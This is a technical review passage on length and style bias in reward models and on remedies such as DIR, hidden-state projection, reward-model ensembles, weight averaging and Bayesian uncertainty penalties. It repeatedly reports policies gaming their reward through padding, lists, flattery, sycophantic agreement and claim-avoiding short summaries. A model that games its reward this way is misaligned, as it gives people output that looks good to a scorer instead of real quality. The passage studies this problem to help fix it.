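The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 41 points to 10, so the reward model relied much less on style. But accuracy also fell in the Normal condition, where both answers have the same style, and fell substantially on RewardBench. Li, Cheng and colleagues call this overcorrection and use λ = 1 in their main experiments. They therefore trained their policies with a reward model that still did slightly worse than chance when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

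### What happened to DIR's policies

The researchers used PPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against each reward model and tested the policies on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. ALBM is an earlier method that penalises the correlation between reward and length. The second column leaves out TriviaQA, the factual-question benchmark on which Lamparth and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they applied a length penalty.

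| Reward used for PPO | Average of nine benchmarks | Average without TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| Public Skywork reward model | 63.3 | 65.1 |
| Fixed length penalty | 61.4 | 63.1 |
| ALBM | 63.9 | 65.4 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 67.5 |

DIR had the best average, 3.4 points above the starting model. Most of that gain came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6 to 55.9 per cent. It also rose to 49.0 per cent with the uncorrected Skywork reward model and 47.2 with the fixed penalty, so much of the gain did not depend on DIR's way of removing length bias. On the other eight benchmarks, DIR still had the highest average, but it was only 0.9 points above the starting model and 0.7 above the next best method, InfoRM, which compresses the reward model's hidden state without targeting a named bias. The other four rewards left the policy worse than it started on those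 eight benchmarks.

The fixed penalty of 0.001 per unit of length did the most harm, lowering accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 83.9 to 76.0 per cent, but a second starting model with less prior training improved slightly under the same penalty.

On Arena-Hard, the DIR policy's answers averaged 679 tokens, 10 per cent fewer than the 754 of what the paper calls "the verbose original baseline". The ALBM policy averaged 722. The baseline could be the starting model, in which case PPO made the answers shorter than they were before training, or a policy trained on an uncorrected reward, in which case DIR may only have limited their growth.

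The AlpacaEval results suggest that DIR's policy still won many comparisons because its answers were longer. It won 31.3 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, but only 19.7 per cent after the correction for length. The win rate of the policy trained on the Skywork reward model fell further, from 29.4 to 13.2 per cent. DIR's advantage is therefore larger after the correction, as one would expect if the method works.

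DIR can also target formatting if the label records which answer has bold type or lists. Li, Cheng and colleagues tested this by repeating an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues took a dataset of 71,600 pairs and added a few pairs whose answers differ only in format.

| Reward model | Prefers bold type | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| Trained without the biased pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% |
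| Zhang and colleagues' own correction | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% |

All three remedies brought the preference close to 50 per cent. Removing the biased pairs lowered scores by 4 to 8 points in every category of RewardBench, whereas DIR improved on the plain model in three categories and lost 5 points in the fourth. These results are much clearer than those for length, but the task was easier. The researchers had created the bias from pairs that differed only in format, so removing it did not require separating format from content. They tested only the reward models for this bias and did not train policies on them.

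### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues correct reward models that others have trained. They first measured length bias in five of them, using problems from GSM8K. For each problem they collected a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). People often dislike padding, so scoring the verbose answer below the concise one may be justified, but scoring it below the incorrect one is clearly a mistake. The table shows how often each model ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one.

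| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |

The older DeBERTa model could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, and its 83.7 per cent score came from preferring the longer answer. The four recent models are biased towards shorter answers. The AllenAI model ranked the verbose correct answer above the incorrect one only slightly more often than chance. Fein and colleagues attribute the preference for shorter answers to developers curating training data against verbosity, which would make it an overcorrection. A fixed length penalty would worsen these models'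 errors.

The correction starts by finding a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to verbosity. The researchers average the hidden states of the verbose correct answers, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to a vector p of length 1. They then remove this direction from the hidden state h of any answer:

corrected h = h − α(p·h)p

The strength α is 1 in all the length experiments, so the correction subtracts (p·h)(w·p) from the score w·h. Suppose a reward model penalises verbosity, with w·p = −0.1, and p·h is 5 for a concise answer and 20 for a padded one. The correction adds 0.5 points to the concise answer's score and 2.0 to the padded one's. If w·p were +0.1, it would subtract the same amounts. The developer therefore does not have to know beforehand whether a model favours or penalises length. The correction also takes little compute, since removing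 p from every hidden state is equivalent to changing the weights w once.

After the correction, three of the four recent models ranked verbose correct answers significantly more accurately, and accuracy on the concise answers barely changed. The improvement for the Llama version of Skywork was too small to be significant. DeBERTa fell to roughly chance on both kinds of answer, because its scores had reflected little besides length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, went from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The researchers describe this as no worse than before, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

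On RewardBench 2 answers, the correction lowered the rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa. It raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model because it removed a penalty on verbosity. A developer who judged the correction by this correlation alone would have rejected it for the AllenAI model.

Fein and colleagues tested the correction with best-of-N selection from 64 candidates written by a small Llama model, but did not train any policies. On GSM8K, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. DeBERTa accounts for the whole gain, rising from 32.8 to 36.4, while none of the recent models changed by more than 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction helped four of the five models, but the answers selected by the corrected AllenAI model won only 46.2 per cent of length-controlled comparisons with the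 uncorrected model's choices.

The AlpacaEval test used a new direction, calculated from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt, instead of the one found on GSM8K. Those answers were not matched for quality, so the new direction may partly reflect differences in quality as well as length. Matched examples are much harder to obtain for open-ended prompts, where correctness can't be checked automatically.

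### Biases that resist the projection

The same procedure worked well for hedging. When the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the five models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. Removing the hedging direction reduced this drop to less than 2 points for every model. Hedging also matters for length corrections, because the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested seems to have made the policy trained with it more confident. The same procedure reduced position bias, a preference for options listed first or last, in some models but left it almost unchanged in others.

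Removing the direction for agreement did not work as a correction for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. The correction reduced agreement with users whether they were wrong or right. On the BigBench questions, it lowered the rate at which the 8-billion-parameter Qwen version of Skywork endorsed wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent, but it also lowered the rate at which correct suggestions helped the model from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. For the AllenAI model on GSM8K, the correction made both rates worse.

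The researchers attribute this to how the models represent agreement. They trained classifiers to distinguish justified from unjustified agreement using the hidden state, and for four of the five models the classifiers did at best slightly better than chance. If both kinds of agreement lie along the same direction, removing that direction removes both.

Fein and colleagues also place sensitivity to a language model's writing style among the biases that resist projection. They estimated how typical an answer is of one model by comparing the probability that model assigns it with the probabilities assigned by nine others. The correlations between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.37 for answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence that this bias resists projection is weaker than it is for sycophancy. The researchers argue that style is too entangled with content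 for a single direction to capture, but they report no attempt to project it out. In their classifier test, removing one direction left little ability to detect style, much as it did for length.

Other recent methods also act on the reward model's internal representation. A method based on factored causal representations, which appeared at ICML 2026, splits the hidden state into factors that should determine the reward and factors for irrelevant attributes such as length, then calculates the score from the first group. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* corrects a trained reward model while it scores answers, as the projection does, and covers several style features as well as length.

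### The price of naming the bias

Length is often correlated with quality, so making a score independent of length limits how well it can track quality. If length has a correlation of 0.5 with the true reward, a score uncorrelated with length can have a correlation of at most √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 with the true reward. If length's correlation is 0.8, the limit falls to 0.6. The fitted curve and ODIN's quality score are both designed for this kind of independence, and DIR is designed for a stricter kind. Fein and colleagues' matched examples avoid much of the problem on GSM8K by holding correctness fixed, but the method can still fail when the hidden state represents the bias and something useful in the same way, as it does with agreement.

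A developer could try to name every bias and correct for them all at once. Li, Cheng and colleagues tested this with only two, flattery and length. They inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right" into 40 per cent of the training data, more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and penalised information about both biases. The first column shows accuracy when the phrase appears in the worse answer.

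| Reward model | Accuracy against flattery | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 82.6 | 0.481 |
| Corrected for length only | not tested | 0.424 |
| Corrected for flattery only | 88.6 | not tested |
| Corrected for both | 84.4 | 0.445 |

Correcting for both biases together was better than making no correction and gave the best overall accuracy on RM-Bench. But each correction worked less well than it had alone, and most of the protection against flattery disappeared.

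Each new bias also requires its own data. The fitted curve needs a measurable feature, DIR needs a label for every training pair, and the projection needs contrasting examples. Even Group Relative Reward Rescaling, which does not change the reward model, requires someone to choose length as the quantity to control. Developers can supply all this for length and bold type because they have known about those biases for years, but OpenAI had no label for mentions of goblins until the word had already spread through ChatGPT's answers.

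## Do ensembles of reward models prevent the exploitation?

A developer can combine several reward models without first identifying a bias. The developer trains a handful of models, usually on the same preference pairs but with different random seeds, and scores every answer with all of them. The models should give an answer similar scores if the training pairs contain enough evidence about it, and different scores if they have to extrapolate. The spread therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data and shrinks with more relevant data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from disagreement or noise in the labels, and more data doesn't remove it. When a policy finds an answer that one model overrates, the other models' scores can keep the combined reward lower.

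### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several scores into one reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement

Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5.

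| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.19 |
| Answer B | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

The mean favours answer A because of model 3's high score, while the other two rules favour B. With λ below about 0.31, the variance rule would also favour A. The cautious rules avoid an error if model 3's score is wrong, but they reject the better answer if model 3 is the only one that correctly scores A as excellent. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case rule can lower performance for this reason.

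The cautious rules also depend on the constant that a reward model may add to all its scores for a prompt. If model 1 scored every answer to this prompt 5 points lower, its score would always be the lowest, and the worst-case rule would ignore the other two models. The ranking by the mean would not change. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that minimums and medians are meaningless unless the models' constants agree, so they push the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

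### When every member rewards length

Now take two equally good answers, one of them 200 tokens longer, and suppose that all three models add 0.1 points per 100 tokens.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 |
| Long answer | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.70 |

Every rule scores the long answer 0.2 points higher, as a single model would. The models disagree no more about the long answer than about the short one, so the variance does not reveal the problem.

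An ensemble helps only a little when its members all favor length but by different amounts. For example, if three models differ only in their length bonus, which is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 points per 100 tokens, an answer that is 200 tokens longer leads by 0.2 under the mean, 0.1 under the worst-case rule and 0.197 under the variance rule. The variance penalty grows with the square of the extra length, so it eventually exceeds the bonus, but the reward keeps rising until the answer is 6,000 tokens longer. The worst-case rule would remove the bonus entirely if one member had no length bias, but this is hard to arrange when all the members are trained on the same pairs.

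More data can make this worse. In the earlier example, where the longer answer won 65 of 100 pairs, a model whose only input is length learns a weight of 0.62. If each member of an ensemble were trained on its own sample of 100 such pairs, the weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.21. With a million pairs each, it would be about 0.002. Every member's weight would then be very close to 0.62, so the epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero while the length bias stayed the same.

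Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve. Let each of J models make errors with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two models. The error of the mean score then has variance

σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

An ensemble of J models with correlation ρ is therefore equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2.

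They also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. If all the models score the long answer 0.2 points higher, the answer may be 0.2 points better, or the models may all have the same length bias. Distinguishing the two requires outside evidence, such as human judgements of matched pairs or problems with checkable answers. They add that independent noise in a single outside judge looks the same as an error shared by all the models, and propose using two judges whose errors are unrelated.

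For best-of-N sampling, Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on the average amount by which the chosen answer's score exceeds its quality. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the limit is √(2v log N), apart from a constant for each prompt, where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. Using five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 lowers this limit by 23 per cent compared with one model. Choosing among about 2,150 answers with the ensemble then has the same limit as choosing among 100 with one model, so the ensemble delays the problem considerably but doesn't remove it.

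*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable account of averaging. It proves that if a learned reward is close to the true reward on the starting model's answers, the policy's gain in learned reward carries over to the true reward. It also derives how quickly an ensemble's average converges as models are added. However, averaging can't remove errors that the models share.

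### A test against a gold model

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with Gao and colleagues' design, in which a larger "gold" reward model replaces human judges. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their policy 1.4 billion. The policy's starting model answered each of 46,000 instructions twice, and the gold model chose between the two answers. In the main experiments, the researchers then reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree. They trained five proxy reward models on this data, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the last layer.

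For best-of-N, they drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30 per cent higher than the average for a single proxy when the labels were clean, and about 75 per cent higher when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually declined under the mean rule but not under the two cautious rules.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it. With a small penalty coefficient of 0.01, they stopped it without noticeably reducing performance, and the gold score stayed stable when the researchers extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and a penalty that large significantly lowered the final score.

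The next table shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble policy's answer higher than the answer from a policy optimised against one proxy. The labels were noisy and λ was 0.5.

| Size of each proxy | Best-of-N, mean | Best-of-N, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

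The variance penalty mattered more under PPO, and changes in disagreement among the proxies suggest why. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five proxies grew about 2.5-fold while a policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20 per cent with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards answers that some proxies overrated and others did not. Four proxies did noticeably better than three, and a fifth usually added little.

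These results are strong, but they concern the gap between the proxies and the gold model. Coste and colleagues did not measure length or style, and any length bias in the gold model would have counted as quality. The artificial noise may also have made the task easier. Unlike the errors of unsure annotators, random reversals don't favour long answers, so they are unlikely to lead the proxies to make the same mistake.

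The paper's few sample answers are relevant to length. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a PPO policy trained on one proxy kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained with the cautious rules repeated themselves less but still padded their answers with car rental counters and lists of airlines. One gave the airport's distance from the city as 43 miles and the other as 70, although the question hadn't asked for it. The researchers also limited answers to 256 tokens, so no policy could produce very long ones.

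### Members with different pretraining

Coste and colleagues trained all their proxies of a given size from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether this matters. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built ensembles of five that shared one pretrained network and ensembles of five that did not. Unlike Coste and colleagues, they used human-labelled preference pairs, for summaries of Reddit posts and for conversations with an assistant.

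The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. The largest ones averaged 71.4 per cent on the summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But they often picked different summaries when choosing the best of 16. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 57 per cent of the time, and two with different pretraining did so 40 per cent of the time.

When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.2 points above an average summary. Other models with the same pretraining scored the gain at about 2.0 points, and models with different pretraining scored it at 1.7. Part of the improvement a reward model measures is therefore its own error, and models that share its pretraining reveal only about half as much of that error as models with different pretraining.

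A larger reward model judged the resulting answers. In best-of-64 selection of summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting model's summary 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90.0 per cent with an ensemble whose members did not. PPO produced larger differences. The table gives the judge's average score for policies trained on the assistant conversations, using the mean rule and two KL penalty strengths.

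| Reward used for PPO | 220 million, β = 0.05 | 220 million, β = 0.025 | 3 billion, β = 0.05 | 3 billion, β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 | 2.02 | 2.32 |
| Five, same pretraining | 1.50 | 0.04 | 2.15 | 2.48 |
| Five, different pretraining | 1.75 | 1.22 | 2.20 | 2.55 |

Halving the penalty made the answers worse in every row with the small reward models, though much less so when the five models had different pretraining. It still improved the answers with the large reward models.

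The cautious rules had no consistent advantage in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. They subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance, and in the case where diverse small models scored 1.22 with the mean, this rule scored 0.64. Taking the minimum was generally worse. Caution did help in Coste and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the artificial label noise introduced random errors on which the proxies disagreed.

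The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a second judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2 that was not trained on that data. Its ratings also favored the ensembles, but they showed more reward hacking under PPO, with win rates falling as policies moved further from the starting model.

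### Lists and length that no member objected to

Eisenstein and colleagues also counted features of the answers during PPO training, using the mean of five reward models with different pretraining. They found several habits that the ensemble did not prevent:

- About 8 per cent of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike. After training, about 50 per cent of the policy's answers were lists.
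- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post also doubled. In the preference data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
- On a third task, where the reward was for factual consistency with a news article, summaries became much shorter and left out numbers. A summary that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong.

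Policies trained on single members of the ensemble developed the same habits. The researchers report that list use rose to about 50 per cent for three of the five members, so the other two may not have shared this error, but the policy trained on the mean reward still learned it.

Lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones, so the labels alone don't explain the preference for lists. The reward models may have learned to reward something that tends to accompany them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a more general cause. Members of an ensemble disagree about answers that are hard to tell apart, but far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the same direction. If every member has learned from short summaries that slightly longer ones are better, they will all give a high score to a summary twice as long, and their agreement will make that score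 seem more reliable than it is.

This is the most direct evidence on whether ensembles prevent the exploitation of length and style, and it is mostly negative. But it describes what the policies wrote, not how the reward models scored answers of equal quality. Some of the new lists may have been better answers because they were easier to read than the paragraphs they replaced. Better quality is a less plausible explanation for the summaries that doubled in length by copying more of the post.

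### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times the memory and computation of one to score an answer. To avoid this, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained network, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and similar settings, then average their weights to make a single model. Each model still has to be trained, but the averaged model needs no more memory or computation to score an answer than a single reward model does. On a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with a policy trained on a single reward model, as judged by the researchers' "preference oracle". Averaging more models delayed the decline of an independent control reward but didn't prevent it. Both results measure overall quality, so they don't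 show how much of the gain or the decline came from length.

The method has two weaknesses in dealing with length bias. First, it works only if the models share their pretraining, because averaging the weights of independently pretrained networks does not produce a working network. This rules out separate pretraining, the source of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Second, averaging would preserve a preference for length that every run has learned. Ramé and colleagues argue that each run memorises mislabelled pairs differently, so averaging the weights dilutes what was memorised and keeps what all the runs have learned. The researchers themselves caution, in a passage Montti quotes in *Search Engine Journal*, that the method does not remove all "spurious correlations or biases inherent in the preference data".

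### Newer evaluators and cheaper ensembles

These three studies are early, and Coste's and Eisenstein's ensembles used reward models of at most 3 billion parameters. The more recent *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used an ensemble of four language models from different families (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo) rather than reward models trained on preferences. Each model judged a solution by the probability it gave to answering "Yes", and the policy's reward was the average log probability across the four. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward continued to rise.

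The true reward here came from a checkable answer, not from a gold model that could share the evaluators' errors. The evaluators also differed far more in their pretraining than five copies of T5. But the result doesn't show how preference-trained ensembles would behave, because one of the four evaluators was the model in training, the reward was a plain average with no penalty for disagreement, and the experiment measured correctness, not length or style.

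Other recent work has mainly reduced the memory and training that ensembles need. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten linear heads on one Gemma-2B network. This takes up 9.3 gigabytes, compared with about 90 for ten separate reward models, and only 20,480 weights are trained. The heads scored RewardBench answers differently, so they provide some measure of uncertainty. But they all use the same hidden state, so if it represents length more clearly than correctness, they may all rely on length. A more flexible design gives each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of adjustments to the network. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging reward models, cites separate work that compared the two designs and found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking.

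It is also unclear whether disagreement among an ensemble's reward models tracks their errors. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward model's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving suspected this was because the ensemble's members shared a pretrained model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) focuses on a different drawback, the resources ensembles require, and examines whether one trained reward model could provide its own uncertainty estimate.

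## Does Bayesian uncertainty within one reward model help?

A developer can train a single reward model and treat its weights as uncertain, giving each a range of plausible values. The developer then lowers the reward for answers whose scores vary widely across those ranges. This has reduced overoptimisation in several experiments, and it can take much less compute than an ensemble of reward models. But it offers little protection against a preference for length that is consistent throughout the training data, because more data of the same kind reduce the model's uncertainty about that preference.

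### Prior, posterior and prediction

The one-feature reward model described earlier adds w to the score of the longer answer. A Bayesian treatment starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over w before any data arrive. The prior is usually a normal distribution centred on zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value of w by the probability of people's choices given that value. The result, rescaled to add up to 1, is the posterior.

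If the longer answer won 65 of 100 pairs and the prior is broad, the posterior is roughly normal. Its mean is 0.62, the weight that ordinary training finds, and its standard deviation is

1 / √(100 × 0.65 × 0.35) = 0.21

The product under the root measures how sharply the log posterior curves at its peak, and a sharper peak means less uncertainty. A narrower prior with a standard deviation of 1 would change the mean only to 0.59 and the standard deviation to 0.20.

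To predict a choice, the model averages over the posterior instead of relying on one value of w. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the posterior predictive probability is

P(A preferred to B) = average of σ(Δ) over the posterior

A reward difference known to be exactly 2 gives a preference probability of 0.88. If the difference is uncertain, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, the probability falls to about 0.72.

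Epistemic uncertainty is the spread of the posterior over w, which narrows as more pairs are collected. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in which answer wins, modelled by the logistic function σ. Even if w were known to be exactly 0.62, the shorter answer would still win 35 per cent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the scores alone determine this noise. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) also presents Thurstone's model, which gives each answer's score its own variance. With mean scores of 2 and 1, the first answer wins 76 per cent of the time if both variances are 1, and 64 per cent if both are 4.

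Neither kind of uncertainty lowers a reward until someone decides how to use it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives an effective reward that can take two forms. For a normal posterior with mean μ and variance s², they reduce to

μ − s²/(2β) and μ + s²/(2β)

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The version with the minus sign is cautious. At β = 0.05 it subtracts 10 times the variance, so a standard deviation of 0.2 costs an answer 0.4 points. The version with the plus sign raises the reward of uncertain answers, so being Bayesian does not by itself make a reward model cautious. Either way, the adjustment can change a ranking only if the answers to a prompt differ in uncertainty.

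### A posterior over adapter weights

A real reward model has far too many weights for an exact posterior. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, therefore use the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution to the posterior's peak, and apply it only to the weights of a LoRA adapter. The method has four steps:

1. Train the adapter as usual, and take the trained weights as the peak of the posterior.
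2. Measure the curvature of the log posterior there. The inverse of the curvature matrix is Σ, the covariance of the fitted normal distribution.
3. For each new answer, calculate the gradient g, which records how much the score would change if each weight changed slightly.
4. Calculate the variance of the score, Λ = gᵀΣg.

The penalised score is then r − k√Λ or r − kΛ, where k sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the adapter has two independent weights, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. If one answer's score depends only on the first weight, with a gradient of 3, and another's depends only on the second, with a gradient of 1, the scores have standard deviations of 0.3 and 1. With k = 1, the first formula subtracts 0.3 points from the first answer's score and 1 point from the second's.

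Yang and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a proxy of 70 million and up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. As the number of answers grew large, the gold score of the answers selected with the ordinary proxy began to fall. The penalty raised gold scores considerably. The two formulas performed similarly, though very large values of k did more harm with the standard deviation than with the variance. An ensemble of ordinary proxies also did much better than a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further.

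These results cover only best-of-N. The paper's conclusion claims similar success in RLHF, but the paper presents no RLHF results. As in the ensemble experiments, any length bias in the gold model would count as quality.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* uses an even cheaper estimate, which needs only the final hidden states of a trained reward model. Let z be the hidden state of an answer, and add up the products zzᵀ over every answer in the preference data:

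M = λI + Σ zzᵀ

The small term λI makes the matrix invertible. The uncertainty of a new answer is

b√(zᵀM⁻¹z)

where b sets the overall scale. It is small when z points in a direction that many training answers share. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves out a constant error.

This estimate does not depend on which answers won the comparisons. In the one-feature model, with z equal to 1 for the longer answer and 0 for the shorter one, M is almost exactly the number of pairs. The uncertainty about the longer answer is therefore 0.1b after 100 pairs and 0.01b after 10,000, whether the longer answer won half of them or nearly all. The sum also uses individual answers instead of the differences between paired answers. If both answers in every pair have a formal tone, the formula assigns low uncertainty to that tone, although the comparisons provide no information about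 its value.

The researchers' training method, AdvPO, looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable weights that remain plausible. Let g be the average hidden state of the policy's answers minus the average for a set of reference answers, such as the chosen answers in the dataset. The least favourable estimate of the policy's advantage is

w·g − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

AdvPO is less cautious than a method that penalises each answer separately, because it averages the answers before measuring uncertainty. Suppose half of the policy's answers lie one unit above the reference average in some direction and half lie one unit below it. A per-answer penalty would apply to all of them, but AdvPO's penalty would be zero because the deviations cancel.

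In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the last-layer uncertainty rose as the proxy's scores diverged from the gold scores. Disagreement among three smaller reward models did not track this gap on summaries of Reddit posts. The uncertainty from a Gaussian process, a more flexible Bayesian model built on the same hidden states, rose too early on the summaries, while the proxy and gold scores still agreed.

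The researchers then trained policies on rewards learned from human preferences. The table gives win and loss percentages for the method named first, and the remainder are ties.

| Comparison | Assistant conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Per-answer penalty against PPO | 33.5 to 27.0 | 50 to 30 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
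| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |

AdvPO won more often than it lost in every comparison, but the reference answers account for much of its large lead on summaries. When PPO also received them, the lead shrank to 55 wins against 39 losses, a gap that chance could produce with only 100 summaries. On the 200 conversation prompts, the per-answer penalty's lead over PPO could also be due to chance.

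### Scores that come with a spread

Other reward models output a distribution for each answer instead of a single score. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes URM, whose last layer outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. URM learns from numerical ratings of single answers instead of preference pairs, and its score is a weighted sum of the qualities.

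The spread is meaningful only if the training loss gives the model a reason to get it right. Lou and colleagues compared two losses. Maximum likelihood rewards a spread that matches the spread of the ratings. The alternative draws a score at random from the distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating R. For a distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, that penalty averages

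(m − R)² + s²

so it is always lowest when s is zero. In practice the standard deviations shrank to about 0.01. This version did better on RewardBench, but the researchers used the maximum-likelihood version whenever they needed uncertainty.

The researchers treat the variance within one URM as aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement among three URMs as epistemic uncertainty. Both rose on multiplication problems, which stood in for unfamiliar data. A penalty based on this uncertainty would lower the scores of the paper's three examples, all of which have correct answers (one is 233 × 6,124 = 1,426,892). Still, URM's predictions were more accurate when the researchers discarded uncertain cases. A PPO policy trained without an uncertainty penalty won 60.2 per cent of comparisons with its starting model, and penalising answers above an uncertainty threshold raised the win rate significantly.

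The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) of Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) learns its spread from ordinary preference pairs. It gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over a normal distribution for the difference:

Δ ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, s_A² + s_B²)

If the rejected answer's mean reward is 1 point higher than the chosen answer's, the person's choice has a probability of 0.27 when the difference is exact and 0.35 when the difference has a standard deviation of 2. If the chosen answer's mean is 1 point higher, the same spread lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.65. Training therefore widens the distributions for pairs the model gets wrong and narrows them for pairs it gets right.

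Fitting a Bayesian reward model to preference data does not necessarily reveal how uncertain a length bonus is. In the one-feature model, a fixed bonus of 0.62 and a bonus with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 both predict that the longer answer wins 65 per cent of the time, so they fit the 100 choices equally well.

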